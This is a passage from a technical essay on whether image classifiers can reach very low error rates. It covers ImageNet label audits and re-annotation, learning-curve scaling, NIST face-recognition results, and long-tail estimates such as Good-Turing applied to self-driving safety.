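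Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues at Google (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the errors of a large network, ViT-3B, on 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had already collected all the valid labels they could find. The network scored 89.5 percent by the usual measure and 96.3 percent when any valid label counted, which left 676 apparent mistakes. Five of the researchers reviewed every one, debated the cases where they disagreed, and looked things up. In one case the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of its taxis, and judged the network's answer correct.

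The panel decided that 298 of the 676, or 44 percent, were not clear mistakes, because either the network was right, the case was unclear, or the official label was wrong. That left 378 mistakes and an accuracy of 97.9 percent. The panel rated about 40 percent of these mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong, and the rest as minor. Major mistakes therefore made up just under a quarter of the original 676.

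The same study found direct evidence that labels can be arbitrary. The training set contains exact copies of 797 validation images, all labeled differently than in the validation set. The makers of ImageNet had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Where the researchers could check, about two thirds of the copies' training labels were also correct.

### The 2026 re-annotation

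In the most thorough audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) labelled the whole validation set from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, none a specialist in the harder animal classes, and divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones so that easily confused classes came up together. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied the pictures in each class, learned how to tell it from similar classes, and wrote a working definition in a shared table. This reverses the original procedure, in which workers started from a name and a definition.

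The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. A detection program suggested boxes, and OpenCLIP listed its 20 most likely classes with example pictures. For animals, the annotators consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs. Occasionally, the researchers gave several annotators the same pictures without telling them and compared the results.

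By this count, about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8 percent of images that show no ImageNet class, and 33.3 percent of the images have several valid labels. Earlier audits that covered all or a large sample of the set found that between 15 and 22 percent of images had several valid labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their annotators' exhaustive initial labelling.

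They tested ten models on the old and new labels, counting any valid label as correct. The ten included EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels and ranks first on a widely used leaderboard, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model. GPT-5.4 described each picture in its own words, and the researchers matched the description to the nearest class name, so its score also depends on the matching.

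| New labels compared with the old one | Images | EVA-02 correct | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid label, the same as the old one | 28,685 | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| Several valid labels, including the old one | 15,279 | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| One valid label, different from the old one | 2,763 | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Several valid labels, none of them the old one | 1,387 | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| No valid label | 1,886 | Not scored | Not scored |

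On the 48,114 images with at least one valid label, GPT-5.4 scores 72.5 percent on the old labels and 77.6 percent on the new ones, while EVA-02 scores 91.33 and 91.38 percent. EVA-02's small gain counts against the simplest version of the view that labels set the ceiling. If wrong labels were holding down the best classifier's score, correcting them should have raised it more.

### Learned labelling habits

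EVA-02 is right on about 97 percent of images where the old and new labels agree and on about 36 percent of single-label images where they disagree. It may have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including the bad ones, but images that the original workers mislabelled are also likely to be hard. One of them shows a sidewinder originally labelled as a Saharan horned viper, and non-experts can barely tell the two snakes apart. A network could confuse them without having learned anything from wrong labels. All ten models did badly on the mislabelled images.

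GPT-5.4 trails EVA-02 by 16 points on images whose old label was right and leads by more than 10 on those whose old label was wrong. This comparison is more telling because if difficulty were the whole explanation, EVA-02, as the better classifier, should stay ahead on the hard images.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, allows a more direct count because it used new labels for 625 of the classes. On 9.5 percent of the images, the annotators rejected the old label and chose something else. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on 5.8 percent of all images, or about 60 percent of those where the old label was rejected. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave it on about 38 percent of those images. Some of GPT-4o's matches must be ordinary mistakes, and others may be cases where the old label was right after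 all. The difference between 38 and 60 percent is a rough measure of what EVA-02 learned from the labels.

Its steady total therefore hides large changes in both directions. In the 625-class study EVA-02 scored 90.1 percent on the old labels and 90.0 percent on the new ones, but only 84.4 percent of its answers were right by both. It lost nearly six points for repeating rejected labels and gained almost as many elsewhere, mostly from pictures with several valid answers. (Some of the gain was automatic, because this study marked every answer correct when a picture showed no ImageNet class.)

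The counts in the table also show how a perfect classifier would have scored on the old labels. If it always gave a valid answer but chose at random when there were several, it would match the old label on all 28,685 images in the first row and at most half of the 15,279 in the second, for a score no higher than 75.5 percent. Even if it always picked the valid answer that matched the old label, it could reach only 91.4 percent. EVA-02 scored 91.3 percent while making thousands of real mistakes, so a classifier that recognised every object but had never seen ImageNet's labels could still rank below it.

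### The drop on ImageNetV2

Researchers built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, following the original process as closely as they could, to find out whether years of tuning on the same images had inflated the scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. Goldman and Tsotsos cite this drop as evidence that a slight shift in the data can seriously reduce accuracy. Tuning did not seem to be the cause, because the best networks on the old set were still the best on the new one, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

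Part of the extra difficulty came from a statistical bias in how the two sets were matched. The researchers matched them on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows the labelled class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains that this share is a noisy measurement when only a few workers judge each picture. A doubtful picture that happens to get nine votes out of ten looks like a clear one. If the pool contains many doubtful pictures, selecting by measured votes lets in too many of them, and the new set ends up harder even though the average selection frequencies match.

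Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the remaining drop to pictures with several valid labels. They tested 315 networks on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Under the usual measure, which accepts only one label per picture, every network did worse on ImageNetV2, by 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. About 48 percent of the ImageNetV2 pictures had several valid labels, compared with 16 percent of the ImageNet pictures.

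That threefold difference is probably too large. The labels for the two sets came from separate annotation projects, and the more labels annotators accept, the easier it is for a classifier to be counted right. Shankar and colleagues, who checked 1,000 pictures from each set themselves, found several valid labels on 34 percent of the new and 30 percent of the old. ReImageNet has a similar figure for the old set, 33 percent. If ImageNetV2's annotators accepted labels more readily, that explains some of the narrowing.

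Vasudevan and colleagues' review also suggests that real mistakes account for part of the drop. They examined 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 percent were not clear mistakes, compared with 44 percent on the original set. If faulty labels caused the whole drop, that share should be much higher on ImageNetV2. It was about the same, so a network that makes more apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 than on the original set probably makes more real ones too.

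### Why one pass was not enough

Volkov and colleagues could not settle the labelling rules in advance, though they had expected a good list of ImageNet's known problems to make that possible. The annotators kept meeting cases that the rules left open, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or whether a face in a mirror is a face, and each answer changed the rules for pictures they had already labelled. The original rule was to label every visible object, but the annotators began zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide that nobody could have recognised without the surrounding scene, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The researchers then limited the rule to objects that a person notices on first viewing.

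The corrections were often wrong. In the 625-class study, annotators took a second look at images where they had rejected the old label. They saw four suggestions in random order, without knowing the sources: the old label, their own first correction, and the answers of two models, one of them GPT-4o. Where they had first chosen a single label and GPT-4o disagreed with it, they now judged about half of their corrections completely wrong. Volkov and colleagues therefore added a second pass over the whole set, which was still under way when they published, though they expect only minor changes. They acknowledge that if models suggest the labels, the labels may come to favour models of the same kind.

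Different teams of careful people also reach different answers. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier audits and found that 57 percent of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one audit, but that the audits agreed completely on only 33 percent of the full validation set. On the 20,000 images that Shankar and colleagues labelled, EVA-02 scores 96.3 percent with their labels and 91.2 percent with ReImageNet's, so the choice of auditor more than doubles its measured error rate. On another 10,000 images, which Tsipras and colleagues labelled, it scores 84.7 percent with their labels and 91.0 percent with ReImageNet's.

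### Classes without a correct answer

Some of the disagreement cannot be resolved because the classes overlap. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes for what is now the same thing. Each has 50 validation images, so an otherwise perfect classifier that chose between them at random would get about 50 images wrong, lowering its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Merging the two classes would fix that. "Tiger cat" and "tabby cat" are harder to fix because their definitions overlap but are not identical.

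Other classes have a clear meaning but the wrong pictures. Almost every image labeled "black-footed ferret" shows a domestic ferret. The annotators renamed that class to fit its pictures, a practical choice that makes the old labels correct by changing their meaning.

In a few pictures the object is ambiguous. One shows white cream on someone's skin that could be sunscreen or body paint, and the annotators could only guess from the beach in the background. This is Bayes error, and more careful labelling will not remove it. The laptop pair also raises the Bayes error as the formula defines it, because the picture does not determine which label it has, although what it shows is clear.

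Similarly, whether a person pushing a bicycle in a road scene counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist depends on the labelling rules, so the same detector will have different error rates on two datasets with different rules.

### The mistakes that survive correction

After all the corrections, some errors remain that would be wrong under any labelling rule. In one of Vasudevan and colleagues' examples, ViT-3B mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. It made 155 such major mistakes on the 20,000 images, a rate of roughly 0.8 percent. Its error rate by the usual measure was 10.5 percent, so faulty labels and arguable cases together inflated the figure about thirteenfold. But even 0.8 percent is 8 million times an error rate of one in a billion. It may also be too low, since the panel reviewed only answers that disagreed with the existing labels and so would have missed any mistake that the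 network and the label shared.

To give researchers a target with undisputed labels, Vasudevan and colleagues ran three more networks on those 155 images. They kept the 68 on which at least three of the four networks made a major mistake, and called the set ImageNet-M. ViT-3B scores zero on it by construction, and the other three got 9, 19 and 24 right. Vasudevan and colleagues believe that a future network could get all 68. A network that had played no role in choosing the images later got 42 right, which supports them at least in part.

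The plain mistakes were also spread across many pairs of classes, most of which ViT-3B confused only once or twice, so cleaning up a few classes would not have removed many errors. To trace the source of some of the worst mistakes, the researchers looked up the training images most similar to each picture. In one case, the network classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and all ten of the most similar training images showed shovels standing upright outdoors. The label was right and the object was clear, but the training data apparently included too few hammers in that position.

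## The view that data and methods are still short

More training photographs of upright hammers would probably have kept ViT-3B from mistaking one for a shovel, and a training method that made better use of the existing photographs might have done the same. On this view, most of the remaining errors could be prevented in these ways. A ceiling reflects the limits of current data and methods and will rise when they improve, as several ceilings already have.

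### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, described labelling the benchmark's small pictures by hand. He got about 94 percent of 400 pictures right and thought some of those he missed were unfair. The best classifier of the time was right on about 80 percent. Karpathy expected classifiers to struggle to pass that figure, though he thought they might eventually reach 85 to 90 percent. He blamed a shortage of data, because when he looked up the training images most similar to the test images, the training set seemed too small to cover everything in the test.

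In 2015 he added a note that this prediction was "way off", because the best accuracy had reached 95 percent. The benchmark still had the same 50,000 training images, so most of the gain must have come from better methods, chiefly deeper networks and training on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. By 2020 Google's Vision Transformer scored 99.5 percent after initial training on about 300 million other photographs. The error rate had fallen from 20 percent to 0.5 percent in nine years. Northcutt and colleagues found that roughly 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10 test labels are wrong, so the score had little room left to improve.

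Error in the ImageNet competition fell in much the same way. The winning top-5 error dropped from 26 percent in 2011 to 2.3 percent in 2017, the competition's last year, which is the fall the National Academies committee cites. It was about 16 percent in 2012, when a deep network won for the first time, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.6 percent in 2015. The organisers supplied the same 1.28 million training images every year from 2012 on, so this gain too came mostly from methods and from computers fast enough to train larger networks.

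Both examples are famous because accuracy rose past an apparent ceiling. Tasks on which accuracy stalled for good attract less attention, so such examples can't show how often apparent ceilings are overcome. A series of tests that continues regardless of the results is better evidence.

### Face recognition in the NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs such a series for face recognition, using photographs it keeps from the developers. In a search test, the program compares a new photograph with a gallery of known people and ranks the most likely matches. A search counts as a miss if the right person is in the gallery but doesn't come first or, under a stricter rule, doesn't score above a set threshold.

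Progress in face recognition was slow until deep networks arrived. In its 2013 test, NIST found accuracy up to 30 percent better than in 2010. NIST called the gains over the next five years "massive", and algorithms from at least 30 developers outperformed the best one from late 2013. Machine Design, an engineering magazine, reported that 0.2 percent of searches failed in the 2018 test, a twentieth of the 2014 rate. NIST (2020) put the miss rate of the best algorithms as of February 2020 at close to 0.1 percent, with good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people.

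The best published rates have stayed near that level since. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that the French company Idemia scored 99.88 percent correct in February 2023, a miss rate of 0.12 percent. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15 percent for the Japanese company NEC. NEC's test used a threshold set so that only one search in 1,000 for a person outside the gallery returns a false match. That is harder than ranking the right person first, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The difference between the tests could hide some progress, but nowhere near another twentyfold cut in the miss rate.

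The error is still falling quickly on harder photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its new algorithm had come first in NIST's mugshot searches. When matching border photographs with visa photographs, the algorithm made over 40 percent fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The same month, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers were narrowing.

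NIST also tests verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Each program scores how similar the photographs are, and raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases false rejections. NIST's default setting allows one false match per million pairs of different people. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 the algorithm that ranked 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08 percent of genuine pairs at that setting. A learned classifier can therefore limit false matches to one in a million if its users accept the false rejection of about one in a hundred genuine pairs.

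In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's results, gives an example of the change since 2014. Two algorithms from that year failed to match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One of them scored the pair so low that nearly half of all pairs of different people would have scored at least as high. With two algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would.

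Grother lists the remaining causes of error as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury. In 2020, NIST gave almost the same list, naming ageing, injury and poor images. These causes do not all support the same explanation of the ceiling.

A sufficiently bad photograph lacks the information needed to identify anyone, so those errors belong to the Bayes error. Ageing seems to cause a different kind of error. In a test with a gallery of 1.6 million travellers, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to recognise 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys ten years after they were photographed in their early teens. Grother notes that some algorithms do much better than others, whereas all good algorithms should fail about equally often if the photographs lacked the necessary information. Pairs of photographs of the same child taken ten years apart are presumably also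 scarce in training data.

Two further causes limit the measured score. Some people appear in the mugshot database under two identities, so a program that correctly matches their photographs is scored as making a false match. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7 percent of the US population, have similarity scores that overlap with those of two photographs of the same person. If a national gallery held both members of every twin pair and an algorithm could only guess between them, 0.35 percent of all searches would put the wrong twin first. That is more than double the miss rate of the best algorithms on mugshots. Grother thinks people may do better than algorithms on twins when the images are good enough, so even this error rate may not be a fundamental limit.

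Average rates also hide large differences between groups. In an example from Grother, one algorithm at a fixed threshold falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of young men born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such differences persist. Training data probably explains part of them. In NIST's 2019 study of them, many American algorithms had high false match rates on East Asian faces, while several algorithms developed in China did not.

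### The learning curve

A learning curve gives the test error as a function of the number of training examples. Researchers usually describe it with a formula:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of examples, a sets the level at which the curve starts, b sets how fast the error falls, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If c is zero, every tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same number, and the curve is a straight line on axes where each step means a tenfold change. A larger b makes the line slope down more steeply. If c is above zero, the line bends and levels off at c.

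The floor c in this formula depends on the method as well as the task. It includes the Bayes error, the effect of wrong test labels, and any error that this kind of model would still make with unlimited examples. A better model may have a lower c, so a flattening curve shows only that one method has stopped improving.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification. They trained networks on increasingly large parts of each dataset. With very few examples the networks did little better than guessing, but with more examples the error fell roughly along a straight line. For ImageNet, b was about 0.3 for top-1 error and about 0.5 for top-5 error. For language modelling, in which a network predicts the next word, b was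 below 0.1. Better network designs lowered the whole line but hardly changed its slope. The researchers expected the lines to level off eventually but had not yet seen this happen on real tasks.

Five years later, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google did find that the curve flattened, in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2022). They trained networks of up to almost two billion parameters on as many as three billion images, then trained them further on ImageNet, where the largest reached 90.45 percent top-1 accuracy. They plotted error against computation instead of the number of examples, and their fitted curve had a floor of about 9 percent, which they took as support for the idea that ImageNet has a fundamental ceiling.

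A simpler explanation is that Zhai and colleagues' curve may have levelled off because of wrong labels. By Volkov and colleagues' count, wrong labels alone would lower a perfect classifier's score by at least 8.6 points, which is close to the floor that Zhai and colleagues found.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on up to 100 billion images with captions. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion images brought little improvement on many standard benchmarks, most of them built from Western pictures, but larger gains on tests with pictures from a wider range of cultures. How much more data appears to help can therefore depend on which cases are in the test.

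In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained networks on about 500,000 hours of driving recordings to predict how road users will move. Prediction error fell as a power of the computation used, and results in simulated driving also improved. This gives some support to the view that ceilings are temporary, although average prediction error doesn't measure how often dangerous failures occur.

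### What a tenfold improvement costs

If the floor in the formula is zero, multiplying the amount of data by k divides the error by k^b. Dividing the error by ten therefore requires 10^(1/b) times as much data.

| b | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it tenfold | Data to go from 3 percent to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 9 × 10¹⁴ times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | About 2,150 times | About 10²⁵ times |
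| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 10 billion times | About 10⁷⁵ times |

Small differences in b greatly change how much data is needed. The two ImageNet exponents come from the same pictures, yet a tenfold cut in error requires about 100 times the data by one score and roughly 2,000 times by the other.

One theoretical reason b can be so small is the number of features. Renggli and colleagues cite a bound for nearest-neighbour classifiers on two-class tasks, in which part of the error above the Bayes error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. The classifier needs a similar example nearby, and the number of examples needed to fill a space grows rapidly with its dimensions. With two features b is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.1. With the 3,072 features of a raw CIFAR-10 picture, this part of the error would barely shrink as n grows. Real networks do much better because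 pictures of actual things fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixels. The bound describes a worst case, but it suggests why a method that finds a few good features can change the slope.

### Telling a floor from a slow decline

Fitting the formula to a learning curve and reading off c rarely shows whether a ceiling is fundamental. Suppose one classifier has an error floor of 1 percent, and its error above that floor halves with every tenfold increase in data. A second classifier has no floor but improves more slowly, with b at about 0.2.

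| Training examples | Error with a 1 percent floor | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 million | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 billion | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.25% | 0.8% |

Up to 100 million examples, the two differ only in the middle, by 0.16 percentage points before rounding. A test on 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet validation set, measures an error of 3 percent with a standard error of 0.08 points, about half the gap. The gap would be just large enough to detect if the results at 1 million and 100 million were exact, but they are uncertain too. If each of the three results comes from its own test of 50,000 images, the gap is about 1.7 times the combined standard error, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

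Testing all three networks on the same images would remove some of this noise. Differences between training runs would add more, and so would wrong labels, which also keep the measured error from falling to zero. A test set of 500,000 well-labelled images could separate the two curves, as could training on ten or a hundred times as much data. Few teams have either, and those that do have often changed their method in the meantime, so their new results don't belong on the same curve as their old ones.

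The distinction also matters less for safety than it might seem, because a ceiling that isn't fundamental can still be impossible in practice to raise by adding data. The classifier with no floor, for example, would need about 3.5 million times more data to reduce its error rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

### Starting from a pretrained network

All these data requirements assume that the method stays the same and that the added examples are of the same kind. Progress has mostly come from changing one or the other. If a better method halves a, the error halves at every dataset size. The table shows that this is equivalent to having 4 times the data when b is 0.5, 10 times when it is 0.3, and about 1,000 times when it is 0.1. A better method therefore saves more data when the error curve falls more slowly.

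Pretraining is the most successful method of this sort. Researchers first train a network on a very large collection of images loosely related to the task, then train it on the task. The first stage teaches the network to turn pixels into a smaller set of useful features, such as textures, parts and shapes. The second stage needs far fewer examples because the network only has to connect those features to the classes.

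Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of carefully labelled images a classifier needs. Zhai and colleagues' largest network, pretrained on three billion other images with rough, partly automatic labels, reached 84.9 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with only ten labelled images per class, or 10,000 in all. EfficientNet-B7 had reached 84.3 percent with all 1.28 million, more than a hundred times as many.

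This works only where readily available data resembles the task. The web has plenty of images of cats and trucks, but fewer taken from a car's roof camera in freezing rain, and hardly any pairs of photographs of the same child ten years apart.

### Choosing examples

Random sampling becomes wasteful as a classifier improves. A classifier with a 1 percent error rate already classifies 99 of every 100 new examples correctly, and most of those do little to improve it. Choosing informative examples instead could in principle change how error falls as the training set grows.

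For example, suppose a sensor gives each object a reading between 0 and 1, and a single dividing point separates posts from pedestrians perfectly. With n random labelled readings, the gap between the highest post and the lowest pedestrian is very roughly 1/n wide, so locating the dividing point to one part in a billion takes around a billion labels. Someone who can choose which reading to label next can halve the gap each time by picking one in the middle. Thirty labels are then enough, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

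Even if a carmaker pays for only thirty labels, it must still collect around a billion readings to have one within a billionth of the dividing point. The method also depends on the classes not overlapping. If a reading near the middle could belong to either class, a single label no longer shows which half to discard.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, derived a similar result for a simple model of learning. They ranked a pool of examples by difficulty and kept only some. With a good enough ranking, the error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, which is faster than any power law. Keeping the hardest examples worked best when the pool was large, but keeping the easiest worked better when it was small, because a network with little data needs to learn the typical cases first.

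Their experiments also beat the usual curve on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but by much less than the theory allows. On ImageNet, they could drop about 20 percent of the training images with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the ranking methods they tried worked poorly on a dataset that large, and the best existing ones needed a label for every image, so dropping images did not save the work of labeling them.

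Later work has brought larger savings, mainly on uncurated web data, which contains many low-quality examples. In *Data Curation via Joint Example Selection Further Accelerates Multimodal Learning* (2024), Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a small network trained on carefully chosen data to pick whole batches of examples for a larger one. They matched the best earlier results with up to 13 times fewer training steps and a tenth of the computation. If b is 0.3, using data 13 times as efficiently cuts the error by a little more than half.

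Data selection can also remove useful examples. Wang and colleagues found that common quality filters, which keep images that match their captions well, reduced the range of cultures in the data. A filter that scores images by their similarity to familiar ones will tend to discard unfamiliar images, which a safety engineer would most want to keep.

### Possible but unaffordable

The main objection to the hopeful view is that even if the ceilings are not fundamental and error keeps falling as data is added, reaching a very low error rate can take an impractical amount of data. In the best row of the cost table, where b is 0.5 and there is no floor, going from a 3 percent error to one in a billion would take 9 × 10¹⁴ times as much data. Starting from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that is about 10²¹ images. A billion cars each recording ten images a second, day and night, would need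 more than 3,600 years to collect them, and most would be near-copies of the image before. This calculation supports the stronger of the National Academies committee's two claims, at least if learning means adding random examples to a fixed method.

Defenders of the view can answer that nobody makes progress by adding labelled data alone. With b at 0.3, the fortyfold cut in error on CIFAR-10 would have taken about 220,000 times as many training images, or 11 billion labelled images. Researchers achieved it with the original 50,000, better methods and about 300 million photographs collected for another purpose. Anyone judging from the learning curve alone in 2011 would have thought the improvement unattainable.

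That answer is a good reason to distrust forecasts that a given error rate is out of reach, including Karpathy's, but a weaker reason to expect that very low rates will be reached. Getting from 3 percent to one in a billion would take almost five fortyfold cuts in a row, and so far there has been about one on each well-studied task. In face recognition, the error rate fell twentyfold in four years, then stayed near 0.1 percent for several years. The easy gains may also come first, because common cases fill the early part of any dataset and the remaining errors are increasingly in rare cases, for which both examples and pretraining data are scarce.

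People working on a particular project usually need to know what the next improvement would cost. Besides estimating the error floor, Renggli and colleagues' tool Snoopy extends the learning curve to estimate how many more examples a target accuracy would need. This estimate is reasonable for the next doubling of the data. Over many orders of magnitude, it has the same problem as the two imaginary classifiers, whose curves look the same until someone collects enough data to distinguish them.

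## The view that rare cases escape any sample

Even if every picture had one clear answer and every label were right, a classifier would still encounter scenes unlike anything in the sample it learned from. It could classify these only by guessing or by their resemblance to something else. More data would help, but each new batch would consist mostly of familiar scenes. People who hold this view attribute the remaining errors to the long tail of rare cases. They accept that error keeps falling as data grows, but argue that it falls too slowly for random sampling ever to reach the error rates that safety engineering requires.

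### Estimating what a sample has missed

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample so far. Alan Turing and Irving Good found a way to estimate it from the sample itself. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to their work in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of kinds seen exactly once. If a carmaker records a million scenes and 2,000 kinds appear once each, the next scene has about a 0.2 percent chance of being a new kind.

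This works because each of the million scenes can be treated in turn as the next scene, with the other 999,999 as the sample. A scene is new to that sample only if its kind appears nowhere else, which is true of 2,000 scenes. A new kind of scene therefore turns up in 2,000 of the million trials.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. They built pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though one has 1.4 times the missing mass of the other. Those distributions have thin tails, in which frequencies roughly halve from one kind to the next. Good-Turing works for heavy tails, however, where frequencies fall more slowly, as a power of rank.

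In practice, a carmaker would have more trouble with the assumptions. The estimate requires independent draws, but successive camera images show nearly the same scene, so a strange object that a car passes once may appear in fifty images and not count as a kind seen once. The carmaker also has to decide what counts as a "kind". Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares two scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole. The objects are the same, but in the second scene the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Treating such combinations as separate kinds produces more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate.

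The missing mass is also not an error rate, because a classifier can correctly label a new kind of case that resembles a familiar one and can mislabel a familiar kind.

### A billion test miles

How much testing and fixing can achieve depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers who drive it for a billion miles and fix every problem they find. He compared a world with 100 equally common kinds of surprise to one with 100,000. The table adds to his comparison the number of kinds that the engineers would see exactly once.

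| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of a given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | All, about ten times each | About 1 percent |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

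Both tests produce about 1,000 surprises, but engineers can tell which world they are in by counting the kinds seen only once. With 990 of these in a billion miles, the Good-Turing estimate is one new kind every 1.01 million miles, the same figure that Koopman calculated for the car after its fixes. Engineers could therefore learn from their own records that the fixes had achieved almost nothing. More driving would help only slowly. After 100 billion miles, each of the 100,000 kinds would have appeared once on average, but 37 percent of them would not have appeared at all.

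Equally common kinds are a simplification. With K of them, the share still unseen after n cases is about e^(−n/K), as *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows, so the missing mass collapses once n is several times K. A long tail has no such point. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a program that memorises the label of every case it sees and fails on every new kind, so that its error rate equals the missing mass. He assumed that labels are always correct and that the frequency of a kind falls as a power of its rank. If that power is β, then:

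error ∝ n^(−(β − 1)/β)

If β is 2, so that the tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common, cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If β is 1.25, it takes 100,000 times as much. Rarity can therefore produce the slow learning curves that researchers measure, even without ambiguous inputs or wrong labels. Even if β is 2, reducing the error to one in a billion would take more than 10¹⁷ examples.

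Nobody knows which of these cases describes real driving. Koopman's slide labels the real world a heavy-tailed distribution, with a question mark. Research datasets are too small to settle it. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used an industrial collection of 8,192 hours of driving, covering over 400,000 kilometres (about 250,000 miles) in more than ten countries. At one surprise per million miles, a dataset that size would contain 0.25 surprises on average.

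### Why a long tail forces memorisation

Neural networks usually fit almost all of their training labels, including those of strange and mislabelled examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner has to do this when the data are long-tailed, although textbooks had long treated it as a fault because a model that fits noise should do worse on new data. By his definition, a learner has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on that example but would probably have got it wrong otherwise.

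The argument assumes that a class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, differing in species, angle and background, and that the learner does not know how common each kind is. It cannot reliably classify a kind until it has seen an example. In a sample of n pictures, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these each make up about one in n of all pictures, so similar pictures will probably appear again, and remembering the label will help classify them. Others are outliers that will almost never recur. No learner can tell the two apart from a single example. In a long-tailed distribution, the useful kinds together make up a noticeable share of future cases, so a learner must memorise every one-off, including the outliers, to achieve the lowest possible error. It must also memorise some wrong labels, because it has no similar examples to check them against.

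Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 kinds, frequencies proportional to 1/rank, and a sample of 50,000. About 17 percent of the examples in the sample are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. But even the best learner is wrong about 15 percent of the time if there are ten equally common classes. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17 percent of new cases belong to unseen kinds, and a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten. Every input has one correct answer, so the Bayes error is zero and the whole 15 percent comes from learning from a sample.

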